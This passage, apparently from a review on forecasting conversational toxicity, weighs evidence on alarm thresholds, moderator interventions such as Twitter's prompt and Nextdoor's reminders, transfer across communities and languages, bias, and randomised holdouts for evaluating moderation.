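Waiting at random lost nearly as much recall but lowered the false positive rate by only 4.1 points, so it matters when the system waits. Simulation alone didn't help, because replacing the original estimate with the average risk after the ten simulated replies raised the false positive rate slightly. In a variation that needed less computation, the system waited when five separately trained copies of the model gave different risk estimates. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the false positive rate fell only to 33.2%.

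The most important comparison is between the waiting rule and a higher threshold, which needs no simulations. Kim and colleagues chose a threshold that produced the same false positive rate as the waiting rule, 26.7%. They used the test conversations to find it, an advantage that no real system would have. The higher threshold had a recall of 66.8%, compared with 68.4% for the waiting rule.

A higher threshold does worse because it uses only the current level of tension. It suppresses alarms at all moderately tense moments, even those about to get worse, and still raises them at very tense moments that are about to pass. The simulated replies add some information about where the conversation is going. After the system chose to wait, Gemma2's estimate fell with the next real comment 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after an ordinary alarm. The simulations can therefore predict Gemma2's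 next estimate, but a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that people had calmed down, because Gemma2 also supplied the measurements.

The waiting rule's advantage over a higher threshold is only 1.6 points of recall, so most of the drop in false alarms could have come from raising the threshold. The waiting rule was more accurate than the matching threshold at every limit from 1 to 9 calm replies, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. But that gain is about as large as the differences between training runs, and all nine comparisons used the same conversations.

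With a threshold strict enough to lower its false positive rate to 16.6%, Gemma2 alone still caught 49.8% of the attacks. The volunteers caught 55.6% at a similar false positive rate, with a margin of error of about 15 points. They may be better judges than Gemma2 at that threshold, but 90 judgements are too few to tell.

#### No gain on Wikipedia

On the Wikipedia conversations, the waiting rule lowered recall from 75.4% to 71.6% and accuracy from 69.4% to 69.2%. The reported false positive rate fell only from 36.7% to 35.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other figures. When half the conversations derail, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of civil conversations without an alarm, so 69.2% accuracy and 71.6% recall imply a false positive rate of about 33.2%. Either way, a higher threshold did as well or better, with 69.5% accuracy, 72.6% recall and a 33.5% false positive rate.

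Kim and colleagues expected a weaker result on the Wikipedia set because it contains few arguments that get heated and then cool down. Ordinary forums contain many, so the ChangeMyView result is probably the better guide to live use.

#### What the simulations cost

Every tense moment requires ten simulated replies and ten more risk estimates. In 10,000 threads with a base rate of one in a hundred, about 3,470 would reach a tense moment at least once if the error rates carried over, so the system would have to write at least 34,700 replies. Looking two comments ahead would take 110 replies at each tense moment, and looking three ahead would take 1,110. Kim and colleagues looked only one comment ahead for this reason. They also used a small simulator from 2024, and a better one might anticipate sarcasm.

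### One in a hundred again

The next table repeats the calculation for 10,000 threads, of which 100 derail. It uses the error rates from Kim and colleagues' tests and rounds the false alarms to the nearest ten.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 76 | 3,400 | 45 |
| Higher fixed threshold | 67 | 2,640 | 40 |
| Wait if more than 7 replies are calm | 68 | 2,640 | 39 |
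| Wait if more than 1 reply is calm | 51 | 1,660 | 32 |
| Volunteers, second round | 56 | 1,540 | 28 |

The waiting rule avoids about 750 false alarms and misses 8 more attacks. At two minutes per alarm, it would save a moderator about 25 hours. That is probably a good trade for a small team, but it might not be for a forum where attacks include threats. Precision rises only from 2.2% to 2.5%. Even with a forecaster as careful as the volunteers, 28 of every 29 alarms would be false.

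### Ranking instead of raising alarms

Schluger and colleagues' prototype doesn't use a threshold. It ranks live conversations by estimated risk and uses an arrow to show whether the latest comment raised or lowered the estimate. A moderator with time for twenty conversations can read the top twenty, so the workload is fixed in advance. The estimates only have to be in the right order, so it matters less that a model trained on paired data overstates the risk. But the top twenty may all be harmless on a quiet day, and on a bad day they may leave out a conversation that derails. The researchers interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators about the tool but didn't measure how many of the highest-ranked conversations derailed.

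A ranking suits the way some of these administrators already work. One described leaving a worrying discussion open in a browser tab to check later, much like the waiting rule. Wikipedia's software had no easy way to follow a single discussion. Schluger and colleagues suggest letting moderators choose a conversation and ask for a notification if its estimate passes a level they set themselves. The threshold would then apply only to conversations that a person had already judged worth watching. These presumably turn toxic more often, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct.

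## Acting on an alarm

In the Mill Road thread, the alarm would come one comment before the insult. A moderator could then step in, or the website could show Ben a message while he types or show the thread to fewer people. These actions do different amounts of harm when the alarm is false.

Researchers have also tested these interventions in different ways. Some counted later toxic comments, some checked only whether people changed their wording, and some asked users whether they liked the tool. User approval is the weakest evidence, because people may like a tool that has no effect on anyone else.

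### How Wikipedia's moderators step in early

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers elected by other editors, and they can block people. Schluger and colleagues interviewed nine of them for about an hour each. They recruited by asking each interviewee to recommend others, so the views may come from a single social circle.

Wikipedia's guidelines forbid blocks and other formal sanctions before somebody has committed an offence, so the early steps are all informal. Some administrators join a tense discussion as ordinary participants and steer it back to the article. Others leave a single polite comment that addresses each side's concerns. The simplest step is to remind editors to discuss the content and not each other. The reminder can be worded the same way everywhere, so it would be the easiest step to automate, whereas the other two require somebody who understands the subject.

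The administrators disagreed about whether this works. One said that a polite third party usually gets a conversation back on topic, especially if that person is an administrator. Another had mostly stopped doing this, because people assume that an administrator who turns up uninvited is about to punish them. This administrator now sometimes writes privately to one of the people involved, if they already know each other. Nobody counted how the conversations ended, so these are only the administrators' impressions.

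They preferred early steps because a quiet word before anyone breaks a rule avoids a difficult choice later. If Wikipedia blocks a rude but prolific editor, it loses a valuable writer, but if it tolerates the rudeness, other people leave. One administrator called the effort to rein in an influential editor "an excruciating process".

### What they thought of the ranking tool

All nine liked the idea of finding risky conversations and monitoring them. One knew of 60 or 65 current discussions that would always be at risk, far too many to follow, so mostly relied on requests and chance. Five said that both the prototype's risk scores and the arrows showing the latest change would help them find conversations worth watching.

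The researchers also showed the administrators several conversations without scores, asked for their opinions, and then revealed the scores. The opinions and scores mostly matched. This is encouraging, since moderators have to trust the tool, but it doesn't show that either was right, because nobody followed the conversations to see how they ended. One administrator disagreed with a high score because the person involved would probably just quit in anger. That would also be a loss to Wikipedia, but a tool that predicts personal attacks would classify the conversation as civil.

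#### How sure a forecast should be

In their interview guide, the researchers ask moderators whether they would watch the conversations a tool flags, and which steps they would take, if 20% of those conversations really derailed. They repeat the question for 50% and 80%. The published paper doesn't break down the answers by level, so there is still no measurement of the certainty moderators want from a forecast.

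The paper reports that four participants believed they could confidently foresee trouble anywhere on Wikipedia. Another four thought they could do so only in particular settings and with little confidence, and one only on a few topics among people they knew.

One administrator would trust a browser plug-in that highlighted a discussion as heated, but was less inclined to trust software that told them to block somebody. This fits how the other administrators described their work, because a mistaken block punishes an innocent person, while a mistaken highlight wastes a little time.

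#### What they wanted that the tool lacked

Three administrators wanted a summary of the latest exchange. Arguments often drift from their original heading, and a moderator who doesn't know the real subject can't say anything helpful. The forecaster that Imran and colleagues built for GitHub already starts by generating such a summary.

Five wanted information about the participants, such as their usernames, time on the site and past activity. The Reddit data showed that a person's record does help with prediction. But Schluger and colleagues advise against scoring people by their past comments, because errors in this kind of software tend to affect marginalised groups most.

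Several moderators wanted to know which comment would provoke an attack. On Wikipedia, *civil POV pushing* means obeying every rule while pressing a point of view until someone else loses their temper. Administrators often go easier on the person who snapped. A forecaster such as CRAFT can't identify the provocation because it learns which words tend to come before attacks, not what provokes them. A moderator who acts on its score alone could rebuke the wrong person.

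### Warning people while they write

*ConvoWizard*, the browser tool described in *Thread With Caution*, shows CRAFT's forecast to the people in the conversation. Its developers built it with the agreement of ChangeMyView's moderators. It opens when somebody clicks "reply" and displays two boxes.

The first box rates the conversation so far. It turns red and warns that the discussion is tense if the estimated risk is above 0.55. The second box rates the user's draft reply. Every five seconds, the software adds the draft to the conversation, estimates the risk again and compares it with the risk without the draft. The box turns red if the draft raises the risk, and green if the conversation was already tense and the draft lowers the risk. The messages mention only "tension" and contain no instructions on what to post.

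With the invented estimate of 60% after Ana's retort, Ben would see a red box before he started typing. The second box would probably turn a deeper red if he typed "You're lazy", and green if he typed "Fair enough, forty isn't many" instead.

The tool was always on for the first 30 days, and 47 people finished this phase and filled in a survey. Fourteen people finished the next phase, which lasted 60 days. In that phase, the software turned its messages on or off at random for each post. The developers then matched replies written with the messages on to replies written with them off, by the same person and at the same estimated risk, which gave 334 pairs. The table shows the replies in tense conversations.

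| | Messages off | Messages on |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on a reply | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Replies in a formal style | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Correlation between time spent drafting and risk | +0.05 | −0.06 |

People took 9% longer when they saw a warning. The last row shows that a draft's risk tended to rise slightly as people wrote without the tool and to fall slightly with it. All four differences are in the direction the developers hoped for, and they show that people changed their wording.

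These results are weaker evidence than they look, though. In calm conversations, people also took 7% longer with the tool on. Because that difference was not statistically significant, the developers took the contrast as a sign that warnings caused the extra time in tense conversations. But 7% is close to the 9% increase in tense conversations, and the second box could also show a warning in a calm conversation. The correlations are weak evidence too, because in calm conversations the risk of a draft fell over time with or without the tool, and it fell more consistently without it (−0.13 against −0.06).

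The new wording may not have been calmer. Asking more questions may show more interest in the other person, but on Wikipedia, direct questions were one of the signs of a coming attack. Some users also seem to have worded their replies to lower the software's score. One kept rewording a reply until the box was no longer orange, and another learned to avoid "you". A lower score from CRAFT doesn't mean that the reader felt any better about the reply. The developers didn't measure how other people answered, so the experiment can't show whether the tool reduced toxicity.

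#### What users thought of it

In the survey, 77% of users found the tool at least somewhat useful, 83% had some interest in using it regularly, and 54% said it had kept them out of a fight. They had volunteered to test a civility tool, so they were probably more receptive than most people. Even so, 68% admitted to having posted something uncivil that they later regretted.

Users' main complaint was false alarms, which 62% called a common problem, compared with only 34% for missed tension. One user felt that the tool flagged everything as dangerous, which is understandable because CRAFT had raised alarms on 51% of the civil ChangeMyView conversations in its original test. Another stopped paying much attention because the verdict in the second box kept changing. Nearly half wanted more transparency, and one complained of having to rethink whole statements without learning why a change had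 helped.

### Asking people to reconsider an offensive reply

Twitter tried a prompt that relied on detecting offensive replies instead of forecasting them. When someone tried to send a reply that Twitter's software classified as offensive, Twitter showed them the text and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised trial in early 2021 with 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt.

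The software's judgments could be much more certain than ConvoWizard's because it had the finished reply to assess. Before the trial, five people rated each of 1,929 replies that the software would have flagged, and for 95% of the replies, a majority of the raters chose toxic. Twitter also limited the prompts to two per person per day.

Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have silenced people. The drop in offensive replies is evidence of less toxicity, and the trial was large enough that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

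#### What people did with the prompt

After a prompt, people sent 69% of replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 just as offensive and 3 more offensive. In 18 of the 60, the author had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Overall, about 17 in every 100 prompts were followed by a cancelled or less offensive reply.

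The same software triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. If it missed swear words disguised with asterisks, the prompts would look more effective than they were. But such edits followed only about 4% of prompts, or roughly 8,400 replies, while the total drop in offensive replies was about 44,000. Even if the software missed all of these replies, most of the drop would remain.

Part of the drop came from people writing fewer offensive replies in the first place. The number of users who wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt was 12.9% lower in the prompted group. But people cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Habitual offenders reacted to their first prompt in much the same way as everyone else.

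#### Whether the answers were calmer

Katsaros and colleagues also looked at the answers that flagged replies received. When the flagged reply's author was in the prompted group, 2.9% of these answers were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the other group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it amounts to 2 fewer offensive answers per 1,000.

It also doesn't show that softer wording led to softer answers. Replies that people cancelled got no answers, and those may have been the ones that would have drawn the most abuse. This hardly matters to a site, since there is less abuse either way. But to find out whether rewording helps, a study would have to compare only replies that people actually sent, matched for how offensive they were to begin with.

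All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study.

### Nextdoor's reminder

Kim and colleagues cite "Li (2022)" as an example of forecasting in a real product. They list it as a post by Cathleen Li, dated May 3, 2022, on the engineering blog of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors.

Nextdoor (2022) announced the "Constructive Conversations Reminder", which it began introducing in the United States. The software assesses whole comment threads rather than single comments. If a thread seems likely to become heated, a message with tips for a more empathetic discussion appears before a neighbour starts to write.

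The reminder appears before anyone has drafted a reply, so it can't depend on what the reply says. In the Mill Road example, Ben would see it after Ana's retort, and so would Carla, even if she only wanted to say where the nearest car park is. Carla would not see Twitter's prompt, but Ben would see it only after he had written the insult.

Nextdoor gave no figures for the effect of the reminder. In its announcement, it reported that neighbours edited or withheld what they had written more than 34% of the time, but that figure is for two older reminders, which respond to offensive or racist text in a draft. It also includes every edit, and on Twitter most edits didn't make the reply any milder. In 2023, Nextdoor added generative AI to one of the older reminders to suggest new wording for flagged comments. This would help the ConvoWizard user who wanted to know what to change. To show that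 the suggestions do more than change the wording, a trial would have to count the replies that follow.

### After somebody has broken a rule

Reddit moderators' view of conversation is more forgiving than the one built into forecasting benchmarks. Heitmayer (2026) analysed interviews with 32 moderators, who together oversee 123 forums, and concluded that good discussions depend on *norm repair* as well as on good behaviour. When someone breaks a rule, a moderator issues a warning or a temporary ban, and the person gets a chance to put things right. The moderators were willing to exclude people who repeatedly refused, whom they described as acting in "bad faith", even though exclusion conflicts with the ideal that everyone should take part as equals.

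The interviews are evidence of what moderators value, not of what reduces toxicity. They suggest an alarm can be useful even if it comes too late to prevent the first insult. The benchmarks count such an alarm as a failure, but a moderator who steps in before the second insult may still keep the thread from getting worse.

#### Chatbots and people who posted toxic comments

Talking to offenders takes time and patience, so Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to do it in *Taming toxic talk*. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums, including one for cute animal pictures and two about India. They invited people to take part if their comments had been removed and had scored as toxic on Perspective. Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, which had no conversation, or to one of several chatbots built on OpenAI's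 GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The first chatbots asked about the removed comment. Depending on the version, they explained why it was inappropriate, told a story or appealed to the forum's rules. Many users found these chatbots condescending. Later chatbots asked more general questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the user had done anything online they weren't proud of.

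| | First chatbots | Later chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Invited people who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The gentler approach led to better conversations, though some of the improvement may come from who took part. The second invitation attracted a smaller share of people, who may already have been more willing to talk about themselves. One user described being lonely and reacting to rejection with pent-up anger, and others asked the chatbot for advice and thanked it.

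The researchers detected no effect of any of this on people's behavior. They compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in average toxicity, in the share of toxic comments or in whether moderators removed another comment. For the later chatbots, they also checked whether Reddit suspended the account, and again found no difference. People who had had a reflective conversation did no better than the rest.

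One likely reason is that the people who reflected had rarely been toxic before and had little room to improve, while those with a more toxic history were more often hostile to the chatbot. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Twitter detected its 6.4% drop with 219,052 users, and a study of 893 could easily miss a drop of that size.

The control group had also agreed to talk and had received a message from the moderators, so the comparison couldn't detect any improvement in behavior caused by that contact alone. Still, a user's promise to do better is poor evidence that they will. That is a reason for caution about the ConvoWizard survey, where users reported avoiding fights but nobody checked whether they had.

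### Changing the thread

A website can also act on a thread without saying anything to the people in it. The mildest way is to reorder the replies so that each reader sees the calmer branches first. Saveski and colleagues intended their forecasts of a person's next reply for this use, but they tested them on past conversations without changing what anyone saw, so their result doesn't show whether reordering reduces toxicity.

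Many sites already hide comments that get too many negative votes. A forecast would let them do this before anyone votes, based only on a guess about what will follow. If the guess is wrong, readers lose little because the comment is still there further down, but its author loses more and will probably never find out that it was hidden.

#### Showing a thread to fewer people

Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022) tested a different approach, also on Nextdoor, in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*. They prompted users to move popular posts out of the feed that a whole neighbourhood sees and into new groups devoted to the topic. They then announced the community guidelines to a random subset of the people who joined these groups. They measured the civility of the comments, the moral values in them and the reports that users submitted.

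The announcement is easier to evaluate because of random assignment. Moving a post to a group about parking also changes who takes part, because people who join have chosen to talk about parking. Calmer comments in the group could come from the smaller audience or from the kind of person who joins. To separate these effects, a site would have to show randomly chosen threads to fewer people without asking anyone to join a group.

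Larger threads and threads among strangers tend to be more toxic, so showing a flagged thread to fewer people might well reduce toxic replies. But a false alarm would shrink a harmless discussion, and nobody would notice or complain, so the site would get no feedback about its mistakes. When Nextdoor introduced its reminder, it also began telling people when it had hidden their post, which guideline the post had broken and how to appeal. A site that acted on forecasts would need similar notices and appeals, although it is hard to explain to a user that their thread disappeared from the feed because of what someone else might say.

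#### Slowing replies

A site could also make everyone wait a few minutes between replies to a thread that has set off an alarm. Under a fast-moving news story, this would at least give a moderator time to read the replies.

The evidence for slowing people down is indirect. Nextdoor describes its reminders as "moments of friction" that slow people down, and Twitter's prompt also makes people pause. But Twitter's prompt also told people that their reply might be offensive, and the trial had no group that waited without seeing the message, so it can't show whether the pause or the message caused the effect.

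The total number of toxic comments and their share of the thread would be better measures for testing a delay than the severity score that Akter and colleagues used. That score depends on the number of toxic comments per second, so a delay would lower it even if people wrote exactly the same insults ten minutes later.

### Matching the action to the certainty

In the earlier example, a false alarm wasted two minutes and a correct one saved forty, so a 5% chance of an attack (2 ÷ 42) was enough to justify stepping in. That assumed that stepping in always works. The less often it works, the higher the chance of an attack has to be. If it works half the time, a correct alarm saves only 20 minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 9% (2 ÷ 22). If it works one time in six, about as often as Twitter's prompt, the threshold is 23%.

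The next table gives a rough minimum precision for each action. These minimums are judgements, and a forum that gets violent threats might reasonably choose lower ones. The last column assumes that one thread in twenty derails. It shows how many times as likely an alarm must be in a thread that derails as in one that doesn't to reach the minimum precision.

| Action | What a false alarm costs | Minimum precision | Times as often |
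|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator reads the thread | A few minutes | 10% | 2 |
| People see a reminder before they reply | An interruption for each of them | 25% | 6 |
| A moderator posts in the thread | People feel watched or accused | 50% | 19 |
| The site slows replies or shows the thread to fewer people | A harmless discussion suffers | 80% | 76 |

A minimum of 25% means accepting three needless reminders for every useful one, and 80% means one mistake for every four correct decisions. Gemma2's alarms went off 2.2 times as often in conversations that derailed, and the student volunteers' alarms 3.6 times as often. Both ratios are high enough for the first row only. If one thread in a hundred derails, even the first row requires a ratio of 11. A moderator could still use a ranking, which doesn't need a minimum.

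A platform may have to send many reminders to change one reply. On Twitter, about six prompts led to one cancelled or milder reply. Suppose reminders based on a forecast were just as persuasive whenever the forecast was right. In a forum where one thread in twenty derails, Gemma2's precision is 10.5%, so it would take more than 50 reminders to get the same result. If one thread in a hundred derailed, it would take about 250. Twitter users also became more likely to send the reply unchanged with each further prompt, even though those prompts were nearly always justified.

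The actions in the lower rows therefore need better evidence than a forecast alone. A moderator who reads the flagged threads can dismiss most of the false alarms and post only in the few threads that look bad, so the forecast only has to be good enough to justify the reading. A detector can also check each new draft in a flagged thread. In the Mill Road thread, the alarm after Ana's retort could alert a moderator, and Ben could be shown a prompt only after he had typed something insulting.

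No level of precision justifies removing comments or blocking people because of an alarm. Wikipedia's rule against sanctions before an offence would make sense even if forecasts were perfect, because they predict what will happen in a thread rather than what a particular person will do. In the Mill Road thread, Ana's comment set off the alarm, but it was Ben who insulted her.

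## Where the forecasts fail

### Attacks without warning

Forecasts rely on earlier comments, but some attacks follow nothing unusual. Imran and colleagues looked for turning points in 198 toxic GitHub threads and found none in 34 of them (17%). They left those threads out of their test, along with 5 on which they couldn't agree, so their best model's F1 of 0.90 covers only the other 159. If the test had included the 34 threads without turning points, the model would probably have missed them all, lowering its F1 to 0.81 and its recall from 86% to 71%.

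The test also leaves out threads that open with abuse. GPT-4o found toxic comments in 273 locked threads, but only 175 remained after the researchers checked the labels and dropped every thread whose first post was toxic. Corrected labels may explain part of that drop. The rest of the dropped threads opened with a toxic post, so there were no earlier comments to forecast from. The Wikipedia and ChangeMyView benchmarks similarly leave out attacks by newcomers to a conversation.

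Attacks with warning signs can still come too quickly for anyone to act. In their earlier GitHub paper, Imran and colleagues found that the first toxic comment came within an hour of the comment before it in 105 of 202 threads. A forecaster that raised its alarm only after that preceding comment would give a maintainer less than an hour to act in about half of the threads.

To find out which missed attacks were predictable, a team could hide the attacks, mix those threads with civil ones, and ask people which would turn toxic. If people can't tell either, a better model of the text probably won't help. The GitHub researchers knew that all 198 threads had turned toxic when they looked for turning points, and hindsight makes such points easier to find, so more than 17% of attacks may surprise someone reading a thread as it unfolds. Published recall figures should cover all the toxic threads,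 with the sudden attacks also listed separately.

### Moving to another community

Yuan and colleagues trained forecasters on one community and tested them on the others. The table shows the F1 scores of their main speech-act model, averaged over derailed and civil conversations and over several training set sizes, where guessing scores 50.

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on ChangeMyView | Tested on GitHub |
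|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62.5 | 51.2 | 62.9 |
| ChangeMyView | 61.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| GitHub | 50.7 | 34.2 | 71.6 |

The model trained on ChangeMyView did almost as well on Wikipedia as the model trained there. The Wikipedia model was barely better than guessing on ChangeMyView, where blunt disagreement is normal. The GitHub model scored 34.2 on ChangeMyView, far below guessing. It was probably giving nearly every conversation the same answer, since a system that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of 33.3 when half the conversations derail.

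When a model is moved to a new platform, much of the drop in performance comes from keeping the old threshold. On Wikipedia, a model trained on GitHub ranked conversations by risk almost as well as the model trained on Wikipedia, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 66.5 against 66.9. Its F1 was still no better than guessing, because its threshold was set on the GitHub data, where far fewer conversations derailed.

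More training data doesn't always help a model work on another platform. When the researchers trained the speech-act model on all 11,802 ChangeMyView conversations, it no longer outperformed the text-only models on GitHub. They suggest that it had adapted too closely to ChangeMyView. A second version, which relied more on speech acts and less on wording, did better on GitHub.

Saveski and colleagues also trained models on one of their two Twitter datasets and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell by 1.7% to 6.2% for predictions about whole conversations and by less than 1% for predictions about a person's next reply. These results are encouraging for models that rely mostly on the reply tree and the ties between people, but the test was fairly easy because both datasets came from the same website at around the same time, were largely about American news and politics, and were labelled by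 Perspective.

A forum can check for some of these problems before it labels anything. It can run the borrowed model on a few hundred old threads and count how many it flags. If the model flags nearly every thread, or none, the threshold is wrong. The forum can also compare its vocabulary with that of the training data. Yuan and colleagues compared the vocabulary of 3,000 comments from each community and found that GitHub differed most from the other two. Software developers "kill" processes and "dump" data, and Imran and colleagues point out that such words can mislead a general toxicity detector.

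### Other languages

Evidence about languages other than English is limited. Kim and colleagues tested their waiting rule only on English discussions, Yuan and colleagues describe their datasets as mostly English, and Imran and colleagues removed non-English threads. The Italian study of football and election conversations is an exception, but it trained and tested its models in a single language. Researchers have apparently not yet trained a forecaster of personal attacks in one language and tested it in another.

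The closest work concerns related tasks. *Anger Breeds Controversy* (2022) covers French and German Reddit forums as well as English ones, and uses software that recognises emotions in many languages. But it detects controversial discussions, which it defines as those with at least one comment that Reddit has marked as controversial, so a lively and polite disagreement could qualify.

Forecasts trained on one language may fail in another. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) compared toxicity on Reddit in six languages and found that the most toxic English conversations were about politics and activism, while cryptocurrency, travel and cars stood out in German, and technology and gaming in Spanish. A model that learned from English threads to associate politics with toxicity could miss German arguments about cars. Pairing conversations by topic, as the standard datasets do, should reduce this problem,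 but it won't help with sarcasm or different ideas of what is polite.

The labels don't carry over between languages either. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a social media platform in India, counted a Hindi post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.2, a cut-off the researcher checked against other ways of finding harmful posts. A cut-off of 0.7 is common for English. A team that used 0.7 for Hindi would probably label many abusive threads as civil, and a forecaster trained on those labels would learn to treat such threads as safe.

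### Who gets the false alarms

Toxicity detectors are known to pick up prejudices from their training data, and forecasters could do the same, but measurements of bias in forecasters are hard to find. In 2022, Schluger and colleagues wrote that the flaws of toxicity detectors were well documented, while forecasters such as CRAFT had not yet received similar scrutiny. Newer papers mostly warn about bias without measuring it. Tran and colleagues caution that their models may reflect biased training data, and Kim and colleagues caution that intervening may suppress minority views or legitimate disagreement. These warnings are sensible, but they don't show how large the problem is or whom it affects.

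Bias can enter these forecasts in several ways. If moderators remove blunt comments more readily when they come from one group, a model trained on those removals will learn to associate that group's way of talking with trouble. A commenter whose dialect uses fewer hedges, or who says plainly that a policy is bad, shows some of the same signals as a future attacker. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to label speech acts, and acknowledge that it may carry biases about culture and dialect. In Kim and colleagues' system, a language model simulates the next reply. If it produced angrier replies to one dialect than to another, the system would tend to raise alarms sooner for that dialect.

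Even an accurate forecaster can be unfair to the targets of abuse, because it flags the whole conversation, while a detector flags only the person who wrote the abuse. Suppose that people attack members of a religious minority in 10% of the threads where they mention their faith, and attack other people in 2% of similar threads. A perfect forecaster would flag the minority's threads five times as often. If the site responds by showing flagged threads to fewer people, the group that suffers the most abuse also loses the most readers. If moderators instead use the same forecasts to read the threads and protect the targets, that group gets the most help.

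A fairness test should therefore start with threads that stayed civil, because no later attack could justify an alarm there. Suppose a team collects 200 such threads written mostly in one dialect and 200 in another, and the forecaster raises false alarms on 30% of the first set and 45% of the second. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller gaps takes much more data. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 700 threads in each set.

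The team could also edit a thread and check whether the forecast changes, much as Yue did by swapping "you" for "they". For example, replacing the name of one religion with another in a thread about opening hours should barely change the forecast. This method needs no information about who the commenters are, but it can miss biases that depend on a whole style of writing, and an edit can change a comment's meaning.

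### Missing comments and shrinking access

A live forecaster reads comments as they arrive, but researchers usually collect them months or years later, when some have disappeared. On ChangeMyView, the missing comments include the attacks that the forecaster is meant to predict. When a moderator removes an attack, only the word "deleted" remains, according to *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment* (2023). Researchers can still train a forecaster, but they can't check whether the removed comment was an attack, tell a mild insult from a threat, or apply a new definition of toxicity to it.

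Tran and colleagues reasonably left out conversations with other deleted comments, but this may have removed arguments that cooled down after someone deleted a comment they regretted. If Ben had deleted "You're lazy" after a minute and apologised, for example, the dataset would have left out the thread.

Whole discussions on GitHub can disappear. Imran and colleagues could not collect all the comparison threads they wanted for their earlier paper because some projects no longer existed, and two of their toxic threads disappeared before they could look up who had written the comments. Projects with the worst conflicts may be more likely to close, though nobody measured this.

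Saving comments as people post them would solve most of these problems. Researchers could then count how many comments later disappear, and compare a forecaster's accuracy on the complete threads with its accuracy on what remains. Saving comments also raises a privacy problem, because people who delete a comment generally expect it to be gone. A team could store only the forecaster's estimates and the time of each deletion, but it could not relabel the text later.

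Collecting new data has also become harder. Saveski and colleagues could download follower lists every day in 2018 and 2019, but in 2023 Twitter ended free access for researchers and Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study certain risks. These limits already affect the field. The ChangeMyView conversations that Kim and colleagues used in 2026 come from a collection that ends in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so the benchmarks can't be used to test how well forecasters handle arguments in which some comments are written with AI.

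### A prevented attack looks like a false alarm

Once moderators act on alarms, the forecaster's record becomes misleading. Suppose a moderator had posted the consultation figures after Ana's retort and the thread had stayed civil. The log would contain an alarm and no attack, just as it would if Ben was never going to insult anyone. The forecaster therefore appears less accurate as moderators get better at calming people down.

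Moderation already affects the benchmarks to some extent. Wikipedia's administrators sometimes step into tense discussions, so a few of the conversations labelled civil might have turned toxic without them. On GitHub, maintainers had locked most of the toxic threads that Imran and colleagues collected, which the researchers note may have prevented worse comments. A typical thread had only three comments after the first toxic one.

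A *randomised holdout* solves the problem by leaving a random selection of flagged threads without early intervention. For example, a forum's forecaster might flag 1,000 threads, and a virtual coin toss would decide whether a moderator steps in early on each one. Moderators would still remove abuse after it was posted in any thread.

| | Derail | Stay civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 150 | 350 | 500 |
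| Moderator steps in | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The first row shows that 30% of the alarms were right. Because chance decided which threads went into each group, about 150 of the treated threads would also have derailed if nobody had stepped in, but only 110 did. Stepping in therefore prevented attacks in about 40 of the 390 treated threads that didn't derail, and about 350 were real false alarms. The second row alone would put the share of correct alarms at 22% and count all 390 as false.

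Nobody can tell which 40 attacks were prevented. The number is also a net figure, since a moderator who prevented 50 attacks and provoked 10 by seeming to accuse people would produce the same table. The difference between 30% and 22% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the true number could be from about 13 to 67. If it is 40, moderators would have to step in 12 or 13 times to prevent one attack.

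A model retrained on the treated threads would learn the 22% derailment rate in the second row, so it would underestimate the risk and raise fewer alarms. Moderators would then step in less often, and more threads would derail. Training only on threads where nobody intervened avoids this, which is a reason to keep a small permanent holdout of such threads.

Many forums would be reluctant to leave half their flagged threads alone. Leaving only one in ten alone is easier to accept, but with 1,000 flagged threads the margin of error would grow to about 9 points, too wide to detect an 8-point effect. The forum would need about 3,000 flagged threads to match the precision of the even split. It would leave 300 threads alone instead of 500, but the trial would take three times as long. A forum whose moderators can't reach every flagged thread anyway loses little by choosing at random which ones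 they read.

Two problems can bias the comparison. Moderators who step into a thread will read the rest of it more closely and may remove more comments, which would make the treated threads look worse. People who don't know which group a thread was in should therefore label the outcomes. The same person may also comment in both groups, and a reminder in one thread could make them more polite in another, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning people instead of threads, as Twitter did in its trial, reduces this second problem but doesn't suit a moderator who addresses a whole thread.

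### Judging people for what they haven't done

The more basic objection is that a forecast treats people as suspects before they have done anything wrong, and it is strongest against systems that make predictions about individuals. In *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning*, Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2025) predicted how toxic any Reddit user would be in any of the site's communities when discussing Covid-19. They used *collaborative filtering*, the technique behind many film recommendations, which estimates how much someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Here it estimates how someone will behave in a community they may never have visited. They report scores above 80% and propose using the predictions to keep users away from communities where they would clash.

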